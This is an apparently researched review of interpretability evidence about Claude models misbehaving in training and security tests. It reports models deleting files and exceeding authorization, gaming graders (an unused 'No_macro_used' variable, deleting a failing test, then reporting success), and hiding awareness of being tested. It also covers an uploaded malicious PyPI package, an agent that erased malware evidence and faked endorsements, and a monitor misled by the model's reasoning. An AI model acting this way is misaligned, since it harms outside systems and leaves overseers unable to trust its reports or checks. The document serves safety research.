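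Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked the model to delete. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step and sampled new continuations. When the model wrote out reasoning first, it was less likely to take the destructive step. Steering it toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it reason less and act destructively more often, while steering it toward frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive steps than before steps where the model wrote out reasoning.

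When a calm model deletes things without stopping to think, it seems to be acting from a habit of pushing ahead with the task rather than carrying out a hidden plan. The training data gives some support for this. When Anthropic compared the finished model with its pretrained version on the same transcripts, cheating on tasks and exceeding the user's authorization had become more common, while deception and destruction had become somewhat less common. The researchers couldn't trace these changes to particular features, but by searching for matching phrases or commands, they traced some of them to training examples that had rewarded closely related behavior.

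### Attempts at the task, or a goal of the model's own

Overall, Anthropic interprets the model's concerning actions as attempts to finish its work. Its separate risk report on Mythos Preview, which covers dangers from the model's autonomous actions, describes them as observed ways of getting around obstacles to success. The internal readings from the credentials episode fit this interpretation. After each error, a feature for persisting after failure became active, along with features for fallback methods and for changing approach. In the system card, Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk.

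Outside readers mostly accept this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also describes the reckless and deceptive actions as serving objectives users had assigned, but argues that such evidence makes monitoring and evaluation harder. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* takes a harsher view of the configuration-file episode, saying the model knew it was breaking a rule, did so anyway and then lied about it. Both rely on what Anthropic published, so neither independently checks the readings.

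According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an independent behavioral test that gave Mythos Preview and three other Claude models chances to quietly undermine AI safety research. None did so unprompted. When the institute started Mythos Preview partway through a sabotage attempt, the model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases. A model with a standing goal of resisting safety research should have taken some of the unprompted chances, unless it had identified the situation as a possible test.

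The phrase "the user's task" fits some of these episodes better than others. Editing the forbidden files furthered what the user wanted done. Widening the confidence interval made the task look properly done, but the user would have been better served by learning about the leak. The published readings contain no mention of power, escape or any aim that would outlast the session, so Anthropic has good grounds for rejecting the explanation that the model had an unrelated hidden goal. But a tendency to look successful to whoever checks the work differs from the user's goal without being unrelated to it, and it is close to what the reward-pleasing model learned.

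### Reasoning about a grader without mentioning one

Two training transcripts suggest that Mythos Preview sometimes represents a grader when nothing in its text refers to one. In one, the model had to complete a task without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its program it defined a variable called "No_macro_used", set it to true and never used it. The model gave no reason in its visible text. On those tokens, the verbalizer's output included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and elsewhere it included guesses about what the grader would inspect.

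In the second transcript, the model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing. The model deleted the file containing that test, wrote that removing a file is different from modifying one, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. Right after the deletion, the verbalizer described worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Similar descriptions appeared on about 10% of the transcript's tokens.

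Anthropic calls the phenomenon rare and says it did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model wrote. In the second transcript, the researchers found that a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but they found no feature for graders, which the verbalizer's output mentioned often. They trust that output because of the repetition and suspect that their feature dictionary was too small to include a grader feature.

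The instructions for the second task stated that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass. A model that has read this would be expected to represent grading, so the verbalizer may partly be reporting what was in the prompt. The macro transcript is more informative because the variable has no use except to be read by a checker. Even so, if earlier training had rewarded markers like this, the model could have produced one out of habit, without predicting anything about the grader at the time.

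Steering with an edited NLA description could help to test whether the model is reasoning about the grader. In a toy setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such edits to change which answers Claude Opus 4.6 treated as likely to be rewarded. Researchers could edit the descriptions at the start of the macro program so that they describe a grader that runs the code instead of searching its text. If the model is reasoning about the grader, it should then write the useless variable less often.

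The same reasoning often appears openly. In September 2026, Anthropic published a classification of training episodes in which its later model Claude Mythos 5 recognized a constraint and argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the argument was some version of "the tests won't check this". Flagged episodes were 1.7% to 3.4% of samples, depending on the stage of training, so roughly one episode in a hundred contained this argument in writing. A model that made this argument so often in training could plausibly come to act on it without writing it out.

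### Suspecting a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave well only to pass it. Models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test, and auditors can count how often this happens. To detect unverbalized evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes a test without saying so, auditors have to examine its internal computation.

Researchers have no ground truth for what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's readings for Claude Opus 4.6 changed in the expected direction. The readings showed signs of evaluation awareness more often in test transcripts than in real traffic, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

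Anthropic ran automated audits of Mythos Preview in which another model played the user and tried to provoke bad behavior. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, it applied the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns. As a control, it applied the verbalizer in the same way to 465 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Audit turns with clear evaluation awareness, stated or unstated | 7.6% |
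| Audit turns with ambiguous signs | 9.4% |
| Audit conversations with unstated awareness in at least one turn | 28.7% |
| Claude Code turns with unstated awareness | about 0.3% |
| Claude Code turns with stated awareness | 0% |

In most of the 7.6%, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In one example, set at a fictional credit union, a user adds a beneficiary to their accounts and subtly hints at suicidal intent, and the model gently offers crisis resources. Its written reasoning treats the user as someone who may be in distress, while the verbalizer's output describes an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

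The verbalizer showed unstated suspicion of a test in only seven of about 2,700 Claude Code turns, a much lower rate than in the audits. But the two sets also differ in content, since audits often involve darknet markets and threatened shutdowns, while Claude Code sessions are mostly routine programming. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms. A probe built from prompts that do or don't announce a test also agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The figures are therefore better evidence that unstated suspicion exists than of how common it is.

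Anthropic intervened on an early version of the model to test whether the suspicion affects its behavior. The researchers made three directions from paired prompts. The first contrasted an agent that recognizes a test with one that doesn't, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when watched with one that doesn't. They subtracted each direction in turn while the audits ran. As a control, they also subtracted directions made from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station.

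Suppressing the test-related directions made the model less likely to state that it was being tested and moderately more likely to misbehave. Cooperation with users' harmful requests increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with these directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in earlier models.

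This is a version of the payoff test that intervenes on the model's internals. If Mythos Preview were behaving well in audits mainly to pass them, removing its belief that it was being tested should have caused much more bad behavior, especially deception and attempts to gain power, but it mostly didn't. The increase in cooperation with misuse also has a less worrying explanation. Suspicion of a test and suspicion of a user tend to occur together, so suppressing one may weaken the other, and a more trusting model is easier to misuse. For example, in a scenario where a user tries to buy enriched uranium, the verbalizer's description mentions both a safety evaluation and a manipulative user.

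The intervention was weak, though. The researchers used about the largest strength that didn't produce strange outputs, so some awareness may have remained. If the model was behaving well strategically because of a faint remaining suspicion, its behavior would still look sincere.

### Whether Claude Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

Auditors want to know what a model would do if it thought the situation was real. In 2026, several Claude models acted against real systems while describing those systems as part of an exercise, and the internal readings then served as evidence about what the models had believed.

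The incidents happened in security exercises where the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. When Anthropic disclosed the case on July 30, it treated these statements as what the model believed. In its September alignment assessment, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

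One reason is that Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real when it saw that evidence out of context. Separate copies of the model, each shown a single output from the session, judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

To find out whether the model had unstated doubts, Anthropic used an NLA to describe its activations and the **template lens** (T-lens) to measure how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's output indicated that the environment was real, with nothing in the nearby text to prompt this. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA's description referred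 to a real one. Using the T-lens, Anthropic also found that activations typical of words like "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common in sentences calling the environment simulated, at 11.6% of token positions compared with 8.2% in matched text.

Anthropic considers this weak evidence, and it probably is. People call a payment page "real" to distinguish it from an error message or a picture of one, and a model describing an activation may do the same. The figure should be compared with one from a session that was simulated. If 19% of the actions there also produced descriptions of something real, the figure for the incident would be uninformative. The T-lens difference shows at most that the model was a little less certain than its sentences suggested.

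Anthropic also questioned copies of the model at many points in the transcript. Of the 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless, 103 (4%) had NLA descriptions that repeatedly indicated rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer arguing that an action is harmless is itself a justification for continuing, so that description could be accurate without revealing a hidden motive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

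Behavioral experiments weaken the evidence that the belief itself mattered. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, to strengthen the evidence that the system was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its assigned environment stayed at about 45%. A model that weighed the harm by its probability should have become noticeably more cautious. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from taking the original route to the upload, and in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

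The model's own recent actions had more influence. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this momentum. It resembles a habit triggered by the model's own transcript, with the talk of simulation added as an excuse along the way. A persistent goal of finishing the task would also fit, because each further step makes that goal more prominent in the context. Of the three accounts, a fresh calculation at every step fits least well, since the same reminder was still in the context three turns later.

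### Two other models that attacked real systems

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tested at length whether its internet was real, decided it was a replica, and then broke into systems belonging to outside parties. NLA readings showed a consistent signal of rationalization at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but kept constructing reasons to continue. Anthropic found no sign elsewhere in the model's reasoning that it held an unstated belief that the environment was real.

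The researchers also asked this model whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable signal of rationalization, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed none. The value of this second group as a control depends on its size. If it included only the 15 answers left over from the 225, a signal with the same 5% frequency would be missing from all of them almost half the time by chance.

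While looking for a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real one with nearly the same name and assumed that the exercise included it. It wrote that the company was real, so establishing that belief did not require examining its internals. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years did not change its behavior. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share of continuations in which it engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The belief that affected its behavior was about permission, and its written reasoning was a fairly good guide to that belief.

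Across these incidents, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. That finding is based mostly on the models' actions and written reasoning, which the researchers trust more than their interpretability results. But written reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the talk of a simulation led the system to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the system flagged about 50%.

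### The UK AISI incident and newer models

A separate incident did involve concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in AISI's security tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. The Record reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub publicly identified an agent's malware. The agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, claimed the malicious part was an accident, and arranged fake endorsements. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent timed the endorsements to look independent.

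That is a plan about what other people will believe, and none of the attribution graphs or harmless planning tasks contained one. But AISI could summarize it because the agent had written it down. The incident is evidence that a current model can carry out strategic deception with the help of written reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of such a plan a model could leave unwritten. Anthropic's September assessment doesn't cover this incident, and Anthropic said then that it planned a separate assessment.

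The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had already reported readings similar to those for Mythos Preview. Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 represents its reckless actions as transgressions and doesn't always state its reasoning about tests and graders. Even so, Anthropic writes in its September assessment that its audits before release didn't lead it to expect misalignment as severe as what happened on PyPI.

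Newer models do better in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake, which this time was true. Anthropic didn't repeat the extensive follow-up analyses from the real incidents on these simulated runs, so it isn't clear whether the newer models would have acted differently without that belief.

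## How far the readings can be trusted

Anthropic reports that concealment features were active while Claude Mythos Preview covered its tracks. Saying that the model acted *because* of what those features represent is a causal claim, which needs different evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify claims about a network's internals using Judea Pearl's three-step ladder for causal reasoning.

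Joshi and colleagues illustrate the three steps with refusal. On the lowest step, researchers observe that some activation tends to accompany refusals. On the next, they change the activation and find that refusals become more or less common across a set of prompts. On the top step, they take a single case, such as a model that has just complied with a harmful request, and ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. Evidence from one step doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often describe evidence from the lowest step in language that only evidence from a higher step would justify.

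Auditors usually need to know why a particular model hid a particular leak. This kind of question is easier to study in neural networks than in people, because researchers can rerun exactly the same input with one activation changed. But the rerun only shows what the change does, and can't show that the activation has been labeled correctly.

### Information that a model has but does not use

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe identifies the causes of a model's behavior. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar topics, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it preferred "True" or "False". An existing truth probe applied to the model's activations distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

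They then broke the activations into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features first by how closely each one's decoder vector aligns with the probe's direction, and then by how much a small change in the feature's activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. The top 100 of each list had only 12 features in common. Chance would produce less than one on average, so the lists are related, but most of the features best aligned with the probe are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

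Finally, the researchers removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

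Removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped twice as many answers as removing the features best aligned with the probe, although it changed the probe's score much less. The model kept giving valid answers, so the flips don't come from general damage to the model.

A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment times its activity, so alignment alone is misleading. A feature with an alignment of 3 that is never active in this task contributes nothing, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and an activity of 8 contributes 4. Selecting features by both measures had almost as much effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers.

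So this probe does detect something that the model uses, and the paper's title overstates its result. But looking at a probe's weights and naming the features they point to doesn't work as a shortcut. The difference was also smaller on new data. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, removing features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number high only on the probe's list flipped 8.5%.

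The influential features seem to supply evidence that a statement is true, and without them the model tends to answer "False" whatever the facts. In one run, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Calling these features "deception features" would therefore be a mistake. The model was also following an instruction to deceive, so there was nothing for it to conceal.

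In a side experiment more directly relevant to reward hacking, Tiwari and colleagues took a published probe for Qwen3 8B that distinguishes correct programs from ones with hard-coded answers, and tried to break it into features in the same way. The features accounted for only 26% of the probe's score, and the other 74% came from the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. An auditor who looked only at features would have missed most of a signal that a simple probe detects.

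Probes can still be useful as alarms, because an alarm can rely on a side effect of misbehavior as long as the two keep occurring together. To explain the misbehavior, researchers have to intervene on the model, as Beigi and colleagues did when they removed the directions for judging tests and found that the model hacked less.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs support stronger claims than probes do, because their edges describe how one feature influences another. But these edges describe a simplified copy of the model, which Ameisen and colleagues build with fixed attention patterns and with error nodes for what the features don't explain. If other dictionaries lose as much of the reward-hacking signal as Qwen's did, an important part of the computation could be in those error nodes.

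*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, a method that partly addresses the problem of fixed attention patterns. ACC++ looks for the signals that cause an attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part) to connect two particular tokens. It needs a single forward pass and no replacement model. If applied to the cosine problem, it might show why Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from the user's number.

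Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an audit that relied on such graphs would probably miss some of the computation that matters for safety.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) examines a different gap, the omission of inactive features. A graph includes only the features that were active in the original run, and the *circuit-tracer* library likewise calculates effects only for features with nonzero activity. Removing one feature can activate others at the next layer that the graph does not include.

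Li studied sparse autoencoders that keep only the *k* features with the highest scores. Suppose *k* is 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the autoencoder keeps the third feature instead of the second.

| Feature | Activity before | Graph's prediction | Activity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 3 | 2.8 | 0 |
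| Third | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

A tiny push produces two large changes, and the graph predicts neither. Li divides the size of the prediction error by the size of the true change, so 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The ratio here is 0.97.

In five pairs of public sparse autoencoders for the small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, Li's "margin graph", which updates every feature's score and then picks the top *k* again, reduced the median error from the ordinary graph's 0.74 to 0.12.

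However, the margin graph was worse than the ordinary one at predicting what the model would do. Li wrote each graph's predicted features back into Pythia-70M and checked how well this reproduced the intervention's effect on the model's choice between verb forms. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph, and 0.237 for a prediction of no effect. When one feature replaces another, the reconstructed activation changes more than the real one does, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Much of the instability therefore seems to lie in the dictionary's description of the model rather than in the model itself, so a graph can be wrong about which features respond and still be roughly right about the output.

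These results may not carry over to the graphs of the reward-pleasing model. Li's models are tiny, and the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075 for a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score instead of the top *k*. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which Li did not measure. It removes the competition between features but keeps the sudden jumps.

A simple remedy is to rerun the model with the feature removed, which gives the exact answer. On a data-center chip, this took less than a third as long as computing the margin graph. The evidence for the bias features already comes from interventions of this kind, so it doesn't depend on the graph's edges being accurate.

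A harder problem is that different dictionaries divide up the same activations in different ways. Li trained several sparse autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and tried to express the features of one in terms of another's. Only 20% of the features had a single counterpart, and the rest corresponded to combinations. Matching features one to one reproduced a graph with a score of 0.22, and allowing combinations raised the score to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect copy.

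A single "reward-model bias" feature in one dictionary might be several features in another, where suppressing only one could leave much of the representation in place. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by suppressing their bias features as a group.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

NLAs avoid the fixed dictionary, but their descriptions contain made-up claims. Many of these are easy to catch because they are about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied when descriptions go wrong by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and having Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim with the document. Claims about the general topic were right more often than claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the text doesn't name.

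True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to use for judging whether any single claim is true. More training improved the reconstructions but did not make false claims less common.

The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

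All of these checks concern the input text, whereas an audit needs claims about the model's aims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective doesn't test those claims. They divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that describes what the activation does. For example, a description might mention words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from those words alone. Replacing the remark about the model's decision with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstruction.

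The verbalizer's output about the unused macro variable in Mythos Preview's program also has a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterizes it. A mention of code-checking could be enough to identify the activation, but the episode is alarming because of the word "trick", which is part of the characterization.

The argument is strongest when the characterization doesn't help to reconstruct the activation, because if the activation really encodes an intention, naming the right one should help. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* (Sood) provides some evidence of how often characterizations help, using NLAs for two open models, a Qwen and a Gemma.

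Sood asked each model the same opinion questions with and without some form of pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. An answer counted as swayed if it changed toward the suggested option. A simple classifier then tried to recover three facts from the words in the NLA's description of the last token before the answer. These are the results for questions from international surveys:

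| Fact to recover | AUROC from the description |
|---|---|
| The answer that the model gave | at least 0.98 |
| The direction of the pressure, where measurable | 0.81 and 0.92 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The descriptions showed the pressure and the answer but almost nothing about whether the pressure had caused the answer. Linear probes on the same activations did better, so the activations contained at least some of that information. In one case, a probe using a single dimension reached 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions.

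Sood then added a sentence to descriptions, stating either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that it hadn't. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one. We would expect this from Šekrst and Geld's argument, but Sood tested only two NLAs and one kind of influence. On a different set of questions, the descriptions were much better at revealing whether the model had been swayed (0.83 to 0.92), but that set contained only 32 distinct claims, and repeated wording may explain the improvement.

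Auditors often use another language model to judge the descriptions, which can introduce more errors. Sood tested one such judge by planting a word in every description of a swayed answer and in none of the others. The judge failed to detect the word, which would have given it a perfect score. But judges can do better. When two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 descriptions for evaluation awareness by hand, they agreed with the team's automated grader 97% of the time.

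Descriptions can also miss a thought the model has written down. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being retired. Suspicion that this was a test appeared more often in the model's written reasoning than in the NLA's descriptions, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A description with no sign of a motive is therefore weak evidence that the motive is absent.

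The best way to test a description is to use a method that doesn't depend on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the reported answer and not before it. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied more on its own result. The model had probably registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone.

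Steering with an edited description can test a claim about a motive. In one experiment, the instructions offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. The effect was fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers before any steering.

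Šekrst and Geld accept that this experiment links the internal state to the choice, but they point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward certain answers, and that steering would affect all three in the same way. The difference matters for the accounts of misbehavior considered here because a belief about reward could be used in a strategic calculation, while a leaning toward even numbers would be closer to a habit.

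### When a label says more than the feature does

Feature labels raise a similar problem to NLA descriptions. Researchers can test a label by checking whether it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi and colleagues note that success on this test doesn't establish what the feature does in the network, and they cite earlier work in which such scores were high even for random structure. The test also can't distinguish what a feature responds to from something that often occurs alongside it. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" might respond to apologies or to text about broken rules, and neither would require the model to regard its own action as wrong.

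Analysts who know what a model did can make the problem worse without noticing, because if they keep looking for a suspicious label, they will probably find one. Suppose 235 features are active on each token, and one feature in 500 has a label that would seem sinister if the model had covered something up. The chance of finding at least one such label on a given token is about 37%. Over ten tokens, it would be 99% if the tokens were independent, but the real figure would be lower because neighboring tokens share many features.

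Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, choose features by their estimated effect and then read the labels. Their earlier method at OpenAI compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, picked the features whose activity had changed most, and steered with each to see which affected the behavior. But fine-tuning can also change features unrelated to the misbehavior, and auditors often have no clean version of the model for comparison.

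The newer method needs only the misbehaving model. Researchers sample answers to the same prompt and pair one that shows the behavior with one that doesn't. For each feature and each token *t* of the prompt, they estimate how much the feature contributed to an answer:

δ = −(**g**ₜ · **d**) × ((**a**ₜ − **ā**) · **d**)

Here **d** is the feature's decoder vector, **a**ₜ is the activation at the token, and **ā** is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient **g**ₜ describes how a small change in the activation would affect the loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. If moving one unit along **d** lowers the loss by 0.5, and the activation is 2 units further along **d** than average, then δ is 1. If the activation is at its average along **d**, δ is 0, even if the answer is very sensitive to the feature.

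The researchers average δ over the prompt's tokens, subtract the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one, and average the result over many pairs. Multiplying sensitivity by activity is much like the fix that worked for Tiwari and colleagues, who found that features chosen by sensitivity alone had little effect.

The formula only approximates each feature's effect, because measuring the effects exactly would take a separate forward pass for each feature, which is too slow for a dictionary of about 2 million. The approximation fails if the gradient changes a lot between the usual activation and the actual one, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing test the top 100 features by steering with each and grading the model's new answers.

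They first tried this on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then became misaligned on other topics too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They used 35 pairs of answers and compared the top 100 features with the 100 features whose activity differed most between this model and a normal one. More features in the first group reduced misalignment when subtracted from the misaligned model, or caused it when added to the normal one, and the group's average effect was larger. They got the same pattern with 148 pairs from a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

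The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a normal model increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested. They named it the "provocative" feature. It is most active on passages of political argument, the tokens closest to its direction include "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it makes the model write aggressive, inflammatory text.

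Someone searching the feature labels for a hidden aim would probably have passed over one for political argument. Its effect suggests that some of this misalignment comes from an over-the-top manner, which requires no goal. But the published percentages come from adding the feature to a well-behaved model, and the added provocation may just make the answers sound misaligned to GPT-5, which graded them. Subtracting this feature alone from the misaligned models and measuring how much their behavior improves would tell us more about what went wrong in them.

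The method would suit the reward-pleasing model and its open copy. The original model adds an extra verse to most but not all of its answers to the poem prompt, so researchers could sample answers with and without the verse and pair them. If the bias features ranked near the top of all the features in the dictionary, nobody could object that researchers had chosen them because their labels fit the known objective.

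### Checks that make a reading credible

Researchers have checked some of the findings in this field much more thoroughly than others.

| Finding | Control prompts | Intervention in both directions | Random baseline | Held-out cases | Blind search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias features in the reward-pleasing model | Same text without the chat format | Suppression worked; strengthening gave mixed results | None reported | Biases left out of training | A blind team found a similar feature |
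| Directions for recognizing exploits | Honest and hacked programs | Removal only | Yes | New types of exploit | No |
| "Provocative" feature | Paired answers to the same prompts | Yes | Yes | Same feature for a second behavior | No |
| Concealment features in Mythos Preview's cover-ups | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | No |

Control prompts show how often a reading appears when it shouldn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of evaluation awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise floor for their other figures. A control is most useful when it differs from the suspicious case only in the property of interest. For the cover-ups, a control might use the same commands in a session where nobody had forbidden them.

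Researchers can test a feature's effect by steering it in both directions. If a behavior becomes rarer when they subtract the feature and more common when they add it, general disruption is unlikely to be the cause. Mythos Preview's feature for unsafe code failed this test, because the model searched for credentials less often whether Anthropic added or subtracted the feature.

Random baselines show how much effect any intervention of the same size would have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot the typical range for random features next to their results, so readers can see which effects stand out. The baseline has to match the intervention in strength as well as in number of features. In the truth-probe experiment, removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe took away 14% of the activation's length, while removing the more influential set took away only 6%. The smaller change had the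 larger effect, which makes the result more convincing. If the more influential set had instead made the larger change, size alone might have explained its effect.

Testing on held-out cases guards against choosing features that happen to fit one set of examples. If a feature represents what reward models rate highly, suppressing it should also affect biases that weren't used to choose it.

Blind investigation guards against investigators finding what they expect. A good version would mix misaligned models with aligned ones without telling investigators which is which, so that false positives count as errors too. Investigators should also be able to pass Sood's planted-word test. If they miss a signal that researchers planted, their failure to find a hidden objective is little evidence that the model has none.

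Readings are hardest to trust in production models, where Šekrst and Geld say NLAs lack ground truth for the behaviors auditors most want to catch. They propose that auditors report what identifies an activation separately from what characterizes it, mark every untested characterization as a hypothesis, and treat the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. Error rates from test models can also help, but the AuditBench results suggest that they may understate the errors on models that are harder to audit.
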